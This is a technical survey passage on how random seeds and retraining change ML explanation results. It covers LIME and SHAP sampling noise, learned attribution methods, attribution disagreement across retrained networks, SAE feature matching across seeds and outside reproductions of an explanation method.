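In 2020, Bansal and colleagues measured how much heatmaps change with a setting that users normally choose arbitrarily. They tested two common classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classifiers labelled correctly.

For LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, they compared the heatmap from seed 0 with those from seeds 1 to 4. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blur that destroys the class score, and the seed sets the starting point of the search. For SmoothGrad, they varied only the sample size, comparing the usual 50 noisy copies with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical heatmaps.

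| Method | What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | Number of copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

SSIM compares two heatmaps as pictures, so a score of 0.56 could mean that the most important patch changed or that only the faint ones did. Still, 0.56 is far below 1 for two explanations of the same output. The SmoothGrad row probably reflects sampling error too, since a map averaged over 800 copies contains much less noise than one averaged over 50. Sampling error would also explain why the robust classifiers do so well. Their gradients vary less under noise, so $\sigma$ is smaller and an average over 50 copies has less error.

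Meaningful Perturbation originally started its search from a circular mask, not a random one. Bansal and colleagues criticise this choice because it favours objects in the middle of the picture, where they tend to be in ImageNet photographs. Starting from random masks avoids this bias but makes the heatmaps depend on the seed.

Bansal and colleagues also found that seed sensitivity almost disappears from the averages that papers usually report. For example, the insertion score measures how quickly the class score recovers as pixels are restored to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For LIME on ResNet-50, it averaged 0.72, and for a single photograph it typically varied by 0.042 between seeds. If these variations are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs divides them by about 42, leaving 0.001. Consistent with this, varying the number of superpixels changed LIME's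 average insertion score 130 times as much as varying the seed did. A paper can therefore report a very stable benchmark score for a method whose heatmap of any one photograph changes visibly with the seed. The averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model labelled a particular photograph as it did.

### Two SHAP studies that seem to disagree

More recent work has mostly looked at data in tables, where a reader sees a ranked list of features. A common measure of agreement between seeds is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), for instance, averages this correlation over all pairs of LIME runs that differ only in their random perturbations.

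Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained one random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He kept the forest fixed and explained its predictions for 120 people, using several seeds. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions and 0.944 for LIME with 5,000 perturbed inputs. For each method, a typical pair of runs had the same top three features. As a share of all the scores for a person, LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports that SHAP's feature rankings are generally more reliable than LIME's, but warns that no method can be expected to perform best on every dataset and model.

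Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the seed can matter considerably, although the numbers above might suggest that it hardly does. They ran SHAP five times on each case in four datasets about income, credit and diabetes, keeping the trained model fixed and drawing a new background of 100 training rows for each run. The top-ranked features often changed, sometimes including the first, even where the model was highly confident. In their opening example, a credit model turns down an applicant. One run attributes this mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and another to savings, checking account status and credit history.

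The two studies probably differ because they varied different random steps. Three of the four datasets that Hwang and colleagues used have only eight or ten features. Their limit of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible coalition for those datasets, so KernelSHAP draws only the background rows at random. Patel seems to have kept the same 40 background rows in every run and varied only the coalitions. His 0.997 shows that 1,500 coalitions are enough for those 40 rows and 12 features, but another 40 rows could produce a different ranking. A paper that reports "KernelSHAP, seed 42" without describing the background omits what may be the larger source of error.

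The fourth dataset, German Credit, has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so KernelSHAP has to sample the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues note that the seed they set for this sampling had no effect. Anyone who relies on a seed should therefore run the program twice and check that the results match.

They also tried replacing the training data with a few cluster centres, a common way to avoid a random background. This made the runs agree better, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor test of accuracy when the quantity being estimated has changed. Larger random backgrounds don't have this drawback, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stability improved as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000. However, larger backgrounds also need more computing time. One configuration in their study,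 with 9,000 cases, 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions, took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

### Rerun noise as a yardstick

Patel tested whether rounding people's ages into bins before giving them to the model changes the explanations. He first measured how much the score for age changes when only the seed changes, and called this the noise floor. In all six versions of the experiment, binning changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than its noise floor, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's score for age also changed every time, but by more than its noise floor in only two versions. Someone comparing single LIME runs from before and after binning, each with its own seed, could not have told most of these changes from noise.

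Patel could still measure the small changes because he used the same seed before and after binning. Both explanations share the same random draws, so much of the sampling error cancels when he subtracts one score from the other. This is a good reason to fix a seed, provided the researcher repeats the comparison with several seeds. An effect below the noise floor may therefore be real but too small to matter to a user who runs LIME once.

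### A learned method with three seeds

Sampling error is harder to predict when the attribution method involves training. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scores the internal parts of a language model by how much a given behaviour depends on them. All scores start at zero. At each training step, the program draws a random number $k$ and a random pair of inputs that call for different answers. It leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts alone and pushes the others towards the values they take on the second input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the answer to the first input.

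Each step builds on the scores from the previous one, so $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ doesn't apply, and researchers have to repeat the whole training to see how much the seed matters. Arora and colleagues did so with seeds 42, 43 and 44 on 12 combinations of task and model. They scored each run by how well the model keeps its preference for the right answer when only the top-ranked parts stay untouched, over a range of sizes. Higher scores are better. The table shows four of the combinations and the average over all 12. The last column comes from a separate experiment on the validation data, in which they trained ten times as long.

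| Task and model | Seed 42 | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation | Gain from ten times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama | 2.76 | 2.84 | 0.109 | 0.54 |
| ARC Easy science questions, Llama | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.194 | 1.15 |
| ARC Challenge science questions, Llama | 2.99 | 2.50 | 0.426 | 0.65 |
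| Average of all 12 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 0.038 | 0.24 |

Seed 42 alone gives a much too favourable result on ARC Challenge, since the other two seeds must have averaged about 2.25 to give a three-seed mean of 2.50. Using only seed 42 has little effect on the overall average, because 11 of the 12 results are close to their means and errors in different directions partly cancel. If the errors on the 12 combinations were independent, the listed standard deviations would imply a standard deviation of about 0.040 for the average, close to the 0.038 that Arora and colleagues found.

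Whether one seed is enough therefore depends on the size of the claimed difference. Averaged over all 12 combinations, Matryoshka attribution beat its closest competitors by 0.21, more than five times the standard deviation between seeds, so that result doesn't depend on seed 42. The paper also compares many variants of the method, some of which differ by much less. For example, changing one setting of the training algorithm lowered the validation average from 2.06 to 2.01. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $0.038 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.054$, so a gap of 0.05 could easily come from the seed.

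The last column suggests that ARC Challenge is so noisy because training stopped too early. The three combinations with the largest standard deviations also gained the most from longer training. Their scores had probably not settled after the standard 500 steps, and each seed stopped at a different point. More training steps may therefore reduce the variation between seeds for a learned method, as more samples do for SHAP, but Arora and colleagues don't report that variation after the longer training. They also compare benchmark scores and not the rankings behind them, so two seeds with equal scores might still have picked out different parts of the model. The same question comes up for SAEs trained with different seeds.

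### Picking a favourable seed

The table gives no evidence that Arora and colleagues chose seed 42 because it did well. It did better than the three-seed mean on four combinations, matched it on three and did worse on five. Without ARC Challenge, its average would have been slightly below the mean.

A team that chose its seed for the best result could raise its reported score considerably. For normally distributed results, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.5. On ARC Challenge, reporting the best of ten would turn a typical 2.50 into about 3.16, as large a gain as training ten times as long. The 3.16 is a rough figure because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. For the average of all 12 combinations, reporting the best of ten would add only about 0.06.

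Selecting a seed is even easier for a single explanation, because the researcher needs only a particular ranking, not a high score. In the example with true values of 0.30 and 0.25, someone who wants the second feature ranked first has a 94% chance of finding a suitable seed within ten tries. The published code and seed would then reproduce the false ranking exactly. Selection can also happen without dishonesty. A researcher may rerun LIME because a heatmap looks odd and stop when it looks sensible, which selects for explanations that match expectations.

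A conventional seed such as 42 or 0 gives some protection against picking a seed for its results, if the team chose it before seeing any. It helps less if the team also tuned the method's settings with that seed, because those settings may suit the random numbers it generates. Choosing the best of ten trained attributions is legitimate if the team releases that one and tests it on new data, but the test then measures that attribution rather than the method's typical output.

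### How many samples are enough

A paper that uses a sampling method should report the sample count, the seed and the standard error of every score it discusses. For SHAP, it should also report the number of background rows and how they were chosen. The seed lets others repeat the run, and the standard error shows whether sampling noise could explain the ranking. For permutation sampling and SmoothGrad, a single run is enough to calculate the standard error. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the simplest way is to run the method with several seeds, drawing new background rows where the method uses them, and calculate the standard deviation of each score. This gives the standard error of one run. Averaging the scores over $R$ independent runs divides that error by $\sqrt{R}$, so reporting the average is better than picking one run.

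The sample count should be large enough to keep the paper's reported feature ranking stable. A researcher can start with the default, repeat the explanation with a few new seeds, and double the count until the features named in the text stay in the same order. The formula from the worked example can be used beforehand to roughly estimate how many samples this will take. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per draw, a gap of 0.10 between two features needs about 135 samples for a 5% error rate, while a gap of 0.01 needs about 13,500. For a gap as small as 0.01, reporting the two features as tied is more sensible.

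## Explanations after retraining with new seeds

Drawing more samples makes the explanation of a fixed network more stable, but it can't remove differences that come from retraining. A new seed can change the model being explained or, with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool used to explain it.

### Nine speech classifiers with the same answers

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, measured seed-to-seed agreement for networks that classify speech recordings. They fine-tuned (further trained) wav2vec2, a widely used pretrained speech network, with nine different seeds. The three tasks were identifying the speaker's gender, recognising which of 40 people was speaking, and classifying the action, object and location in a spoken command.

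The nine networks gave almost the same answers. Accuracy was 99.9% for gender, 99.0% for speakers and 99.8% for commands. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all runs agree, was at least 0.983 on all three tasks. It dropped to between 0.356 and 0.677 on the few recordings that at least one network got wrong.

Shen and colleagues then explained each network's output for the same recordings with four attribution methods. Saliency is the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from silence to the real recording. Feature Ablation replaces one short stretch at a time with silence and records how the output changes, while LIME silences random combinations of stretches. To compare networks $i$ and $j$, they took the highest-scoring 20% of positions from each and computed the overlap:

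$$\text{ISA}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recordings and $T_i(n)$ is the set of top positions that network $i$ yields for recording $n$. They call the score inter-seed agreement (ISA). Nine networks give 36 pairs. If two networks scored positions independently, the overlap would be about 0.2, because about a fifth of one network's top positions would fall in the other's top fifth by chance.

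For most combinations of task, method and input format, ISA stayed below 0.6. Integrated Gradients usually did best, with a median of about 0.7 for gender in one input format, though the pairs varied widely. On most tasks, even this method did not get above 0.5. LIME barely beat randomly shuffled scores. Some of LIME's disagreement may be sampling error, since it worked with 10-millisecond segments, and a three-second recording contains 300 of them. Rerunning LIME on a single network would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

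Averaging the scores within each word did not help either, although Shen and colleagues had expected it to smooth out small differences. Agreement rose a good deal only when LIME and Feature Ablation silenced whole words, and only for spoken commands. The improvement seems to come from removing the word as a whole, not just from scoring whole words. A short command has so few words that the top fifth is often a single word, but this is equally true of word averages, whose agreement on the command tasks never got above 0.6. In a command to switch on the lights, the word "lights" identifies the object, so any accurate network has to use it. Gender and identity are audible throughout a recording, so networks can pick up different cues, and no method was consistently reliable for those tasks.

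### Why equally good models can have different explanations

Training data largely determine what a model should output on similar data, but they often don't determine which inputs it uses to compute that output. The simplest case is a table in which two columns always hold the same values, such as a length in centimetres and in inches after rescaling. Suppose the correct output equals that shared value and the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Then any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

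The seed decides which pair comes out of training. Since the columns are identical, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays where the random initial weights put it. For a linear model like this one, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the distance of the feature from its average:

| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.3 and −0.1 | −0.2 and 0.4 |
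| Trained weights | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Output when both columns are 2 above an average of 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values for that case | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| Output when only the first column is 2 above average | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The explanation gives most of the credit to the first column with seed A and to the second with seed B. No test on ordinary data can distinguish the models, because their predictions differ only when the columns hold different values, perhaps through a typing error. A small penalty on large weights would remove the ambiguity here, since 0.5 and 0.5 have the smallest sum of squares of any two weights that add up to 1.

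Real columns are rarely identical, but training has nearly as much freedom in how it uses strongly correlated ones. Neighbouring milliseconds of speech are strongly correlated, and Shen and colleagues suspect that each one's effect on the output is so small and noisy that the ranking means little. Neural networks also have hidden layers, and many different settings of the weights reach a similarly low error, so a one-bit change was enough to produce a different network in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

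In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, with ten seeds each on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The data contained nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers counted how often each position in the sequence held the highest-scoring token, and compared these counts between seeds. For every combination of classifier, method and dataset, the counts differed more between seeds than ten sets of random picks would. Each trained network thus had its own positional bias, which the data did not explain. Someone who looked at only one seed's explanations might have mistaken this bias for a pattern in the data.

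### Counting disagreements on tabular data

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, looked for the same problem in 24 datasets, using four tree-based models and logistic regression. The study compared SHAP scores only on test cases that all five models labelled the same way. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. In a dataset on criminal defendants, the feature with the largest SHAP score for a "high risk" label was prior convictions in XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age in logistic regression.

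These figures mostly reflect the type of model. Tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676 with one another but only 0.415 with logistic regression, which can't represent interactions between features unless someone adds them by hand. A smaller comparison is more informative about seeds. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4% of them fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of tree-based pairs and 6.7% of linear pairs. The share for neural networks is not far below the 40.1% for pairs of one linear and one tree-based model. Thackshanaramana attributes it to initial weights and training order.

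The paper nevertheless claims that variation in training explains none of the gap between model types. Its evidence is that pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. The test therefore can't show what happens when the seed affects the model, as it does for neural networks.

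"Identical predictions" is also a weaker condition than it sounds, because all five models agreed on only 68.3% of the test cases on average. The speech classifiers disagreed far less often, so they are better evidence that explanations can differ when outputs hardly do.

### Bad measurement or different models

Shen and colleagues treat low agreement as a defect of the attribution methods. Their networks started from the same pretrained weights, used the same data and gave the same answers, so the networks presumably rely on similar cues, and a reliable method should highlight similar parts of the recording. Thackshanaramana, by contrast, considers both explanations for the defendant mathematically correct, each for its own model.

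The duplicated columns support the second view. Those models did use the columns differently, so a method that returned the same scores for both would have been wrong about at least one of them. Feature Ablation also supports this view. It makes no random draws and measures how much the output changes when a stretch is silenced, so if it ranks the stretches differently for two networks, the networks do respond differently to those silences. An accurate ranking can still be useless, though. When every 10-millisecond gap changes the output by a tiny amount, the ranking mostly reflects differences too small to matter.

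Not every disagreement between explanations comes from a difference between the models. LIME's explanations can differ because of its random samples, and Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that don't affect the output, whatever the seed. Researchers can often find the cause by changing the disputed input in both models. If the explanations are right, resetting the second column to its average will lower seed A's output by 0.6 and seed B's by 1.6. If the outputs fall by those amounts, the models do differ. Otherwise, at least one explanation is wrong.

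If explanations differ between seeds, how much that matters depends on what the paper claims. A bank that has to explain a refused loan needs an explanation of the model it used, so a retrained model is irrelevant. A claim that classifiers trained on ImageNet recognise cows by the grass is about a training recipe, so one trained network provides only a single sample.

### How researchers match SAE features

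When SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, differences between models can't be the reason, because the SAEs are all trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the initial weights. Their largest SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Only 30% of its features also appeared with the other seed.

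To count shared features, researchers first have to pair them up, since the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary. Number 500 in one dictionary has no connection with number 500 in another. What they can compare is directions in the space of the model's activations. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds when it rebuilds the activation. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $a$ and $b$ align:

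$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Here is an invented example with three features per seed:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | **0.95** | 0.20 |
| A2 | **0.75** | 0.80 | 0.15 |
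| A3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.40** |

A2 is most similar to B2, but B2 is an even better match for A1, so the algorithm pairs A2 with B1. The similarities of the three pairs in bold add up to 2.10, more than for any other one-to-one pairing. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three features count as shared. A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, which would use B2 twice. It also gives two out of three here, and Paulo and Belrose found that the choice between the two rules made almost no difference to the proportion of shared features.

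Their own rule is stricter than the example. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of the activations in the smallest GPT-2, the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.14, so a match at 0.7 isn't due to chance. But the two directions still differ. Since $0.7^2$ is 0.49, about half of the squared length of one comes from a component perpendicular to the other.

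Agreement between SAEs can also mean less than it appears to if they share a seed. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in that public collection had started from the same seed. They think the good results probably depend on the shared seed.

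### From 15 features to 131,000

Smaller dictionaries agree much better. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step a language model takes when it reasons in writing, such as checking an intermediate result. They trained an SAE with 15 features on activations averaged over sentences, and repeated the training with five seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched. The largest study of seeds so far lies in between. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features.

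| Study | Model explained | Features | Matching rule (threshold 0.7) | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | One-to-one | 93.3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest neighbour, decoder only | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

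The rows differ in model, training data and matching rule as well as in size, so a curve drawn through them would not show the effect of size alone. The stricter matching rule must account for some of the drop from 75% to 42%. But Paulo and Belrose also varied only the dictionary size on Pythia, a small research model, and the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew. It also fell when they let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training.

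The seed's effect also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice. According to Paulo and Belrose, those studies used smaller dictionaries and an older design, which keeps the number of active features low by penalising the total activation. Features depend more on the seed in the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

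The number of shared features can rise even as the percentage falls. On Pythia, 42% of 32,768 features is about 13,800, and on Llama, 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, but these numbers are equally consistent with the set of recurring features growing more slowly than the rest.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect a core like this. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few items from a long fixed list of "atomic" features, and prove that, under some further conditions, a well-trained SAE recovers an atomic feature if it occurs often enough compared with all the features that don't fit into the dictionary. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. In a test on two models that turn texts into vectors, about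 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. The test varied the dictionary size and didn't measure how often a feature recurs with a new seed at the same size, but Paulo and Belrose found a related pattern across seeds. The most frequently active features tended to recur in all their SAEs, and the rarest in none, though with many exceptions.

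Training more SAEs recovers some of the features that a single one misses, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest partner the algorithm could assign in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments inside longer words. A team that had trained only that other SAE might have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

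### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues reply that features that fail to recur have little effect, and that something underlying them does recur. They took each feature of one SAE and counted how many of the 95 others contained a match. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the others (52.2% of features) and unstable if it recurs in at most 5% (9.8% of features). They describe the range in between as sparsely populated, but it must hold the remaining 38%.

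To find out what stable and unstable features contribute, they deleted features from each group and measured how well the SAE still reproduced the activations and how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable ones still did far less damage.

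Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features, against 11.3% of stable ones, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy. A team that can train only one SAE could use this method to flag features that probably won't recur.

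The second half of the reply concerns geometry. Two sets of directions can fill exactly the same space without a single match. Take the three axes of ordinary space as the features of one seed, and these three directions as the features of another:

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another describe three-dimensional space as completely as the axes do, even if none has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis. At a threshold of 0.7, the fraction of vectors shared with the axes is then zero. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are similar, in that different seeds lead to different directions within the same subspace.

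They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, whereas a feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs. In the real SAEs, the main directions of one seed's unstable features also accurately described the unstable features from other seeds.

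However, the recurring subspace is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features span 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of the 768 in GPT-2. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any set of directions. The comparisons with fewer directions are more convincing, because one seed's directions did nearly as well on another seed's features as that seed's own directions did. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises in this way.

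The reply is a good answer to the worry that an SAE as a whole is arbitrary, because most of its important features recur when it is retrained with new seeds. A control experiment supports this. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed. Retraining with new seeds revealed this failure even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

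The deletion test measures the average effect of many features, and any one of them could be an exception, so the test isn't enough to support a paper whose argument depends on a single named feature. If the feature for Supreme Court citations is missing from the next SAE, it doesn't help the reader much to know that its direction lies somewhere in a subspace of several hundred dimensions. Before publishing a claim about a named feature, researchers should look for it in SAEs trained with other seeds.

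They can also reduce the problem. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces. All the SAEs have 16,384 features.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (ReLU with penalty) | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

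The older design is much more stable but reproduces the activations less well. JumpReLU reproduces them nearly as well as TopK, with about a third as many unstable features. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Another remedy was to pool the features from several seeds, keep those most likely to recur and briefly train a new SAE that starts from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as usual, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

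### What to publish from several seeds

A paper should report how many seeds were used and what each seed changed. In the experiments of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues, the seed changed only the initial weights, because every SAE was trained on the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the seed also changed which texts the SAE was trained on. Agreement is harder to achieve when the seed changes both, and it is stronger evidence of reproducibility.

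The number of seeds limits what a paper can claim even if all of them agree. If a finding holds in all $n$ runs, the share of seeds for which it fails could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a finding holds in every seed tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45% for five seeds, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Five seeds have about a 97% chance of exposing a finding that fails half the time, but they can't establish that a finding nearly always holds. Gerasimov and colleagues have 95 comparisons per feature, so they can report features that recur in at least 95% of runs, which a team with five SAEs can't do.

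Papers should report results for each seed alongside the average, because an average agreement of 0.6 could mean that all pairs of networks agree moderately or that one network disagrees with the rest. Counting pairs also overstates the evidence, since nine networks give 36 pairs but only nine independent runs, and a single odd network affects eight of the pairs. Releasing the attribution scores or SAE weights for every seed lets others apply a different measure without repeating the training.

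Authors should describe their agreement measure in enough detail for readers to judge it. For attributions, they should report the share of top features compared, the agreement that shuffled scores would give, and how closely the models' predictions agree. If the attribution method uses random numbers, they should also rerun it on one fixed model, since otherwise sampling error counts as a difference between models. For SAEs, they should report the matching rule and threshold, preferably with results for more than one threshold.

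If a paper is about what a feature does, similar directions may not be enough. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test, which compares how editing each of the two features affects the model's final output. On DINOv2, an image network, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

For explanations of individual cases, Thackshanaramana proposes a simple score, the average rank correlation between explanations over all pairs of models that gave the case the same label. It was designed for models of different types but works equally well for models trained with different seeds. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four others 89.2% of the time when the four had an average above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when their average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls the score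 a heuristic without statistical guarantees, and the cut-offs may not suit other data. Still, readers can use it to see which of a paper's example explanations would probably survive retraining, which they can't learn from an average over the whole test set.

Each claim should match the evidence behind it. "The word 'lights' ranked first in all nine networks" is a claim about the training recipe, while "the released network relies on the word 'lights'" is a claim about one set of weights. Both are worth publishing. A team that trains several versions and releases the best should say so and report how it chose. Venhoff and colleagues did this for the vectors they used to steer their language models. They trained three sets for each model, picked the one that did best on held-out problems, and ran the final benchmarks with that set alone, so the benchmark scores describe only the selected sets.

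## Two explanation methods rebuilt by outside researchers

Retraining a model with new seeds requires a working training program, but outsiders who want to check a published explanation method may have only the paper, or the paper and part of the code. Two teams in this position have described how they each rebuilt a method. One started without code and confirmed most of what it tested, while the other had incomplete code and could confirm very little.

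### Explaining one class against another

A heatmap for "cocker spaniel" highlights pixels that raise the score for that class. Many of the same pixels also raise the scores for similar breeds, so the heatmap doesn't show why the network preferred one breed to another. In *"Why Not Other Classes?"* (2022), Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang therefore subtract the heatmaps of the competing classes:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

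Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary heatmap for class $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives that class. The weights $\alpha_s$ are the competitors' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If three breeds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two competitors of the first breed get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A pixel that scores 2 for the first breed, 2 for the second and 1 for the third then gets $2 - 0.75\times 2 - 0.25\times 1 = 0.25$, because most of its support for the first breed was shared with the other two.

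There is a shortcut. The network's last step, called softmax, turns the class scores $y$ into probabilities. If $y_t$ rises slightly, $p_t$ rises at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$, and if a competitor's score $y_s$ rises, $p_t$ falls at the rate $p_tp_s$. For methods that are linear in the gradient, a heatmap computed from the probability instead of the score is therefore

$$p_t(1-p_t)\,\phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}p_t\,p_s\,\phi^s = p_t(1-p_t)\,\phi^t_{\text{weighted}}$$

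This is the contrastive heatmap multiplied by a constant, so a programmer only has to start the gradient calculation one step later.

### Filling the gaps without code

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, rebuilt Wang and Wang's method at KTH in Stockholm. The original paper did not link to working code or explain how Wang and Wang fine-tuned their models. On their first readings, the three reviewers also missed that a shortcut was the best way to implement the method.

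One experiment changes every pixel slightly in the direction that the heatmap recommends and records what happens to the class score, the probability and the accuracy. The printed equations for these changes had errors in the indexing and in the clamping, which keeps pixels within their allowed range. Eriksson and colleagues give a corrected version, which combines into one line:

$$x^{n+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{clamp}\Big(x^n + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{n_{\text{tot}}}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\phi^t(x^n),\ \max(x^0-\varepsilon,0),\ \min(x^0+\varepsilon,1)\Big)$$

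The image starts as $x^0$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and changes over $n_{\text{tot}}$ steps. No pixel may move further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The paper gave $\varepsilon$ as 0.001, but the reviewers contacted Wang and Wang and learned that the experiments had used 0.003. Changes of either size are invisible, since neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. But tripling the limit probably makes the effects about three times as large, so an outsider who used the printed value might have concluded that the published effects were exaggerated.

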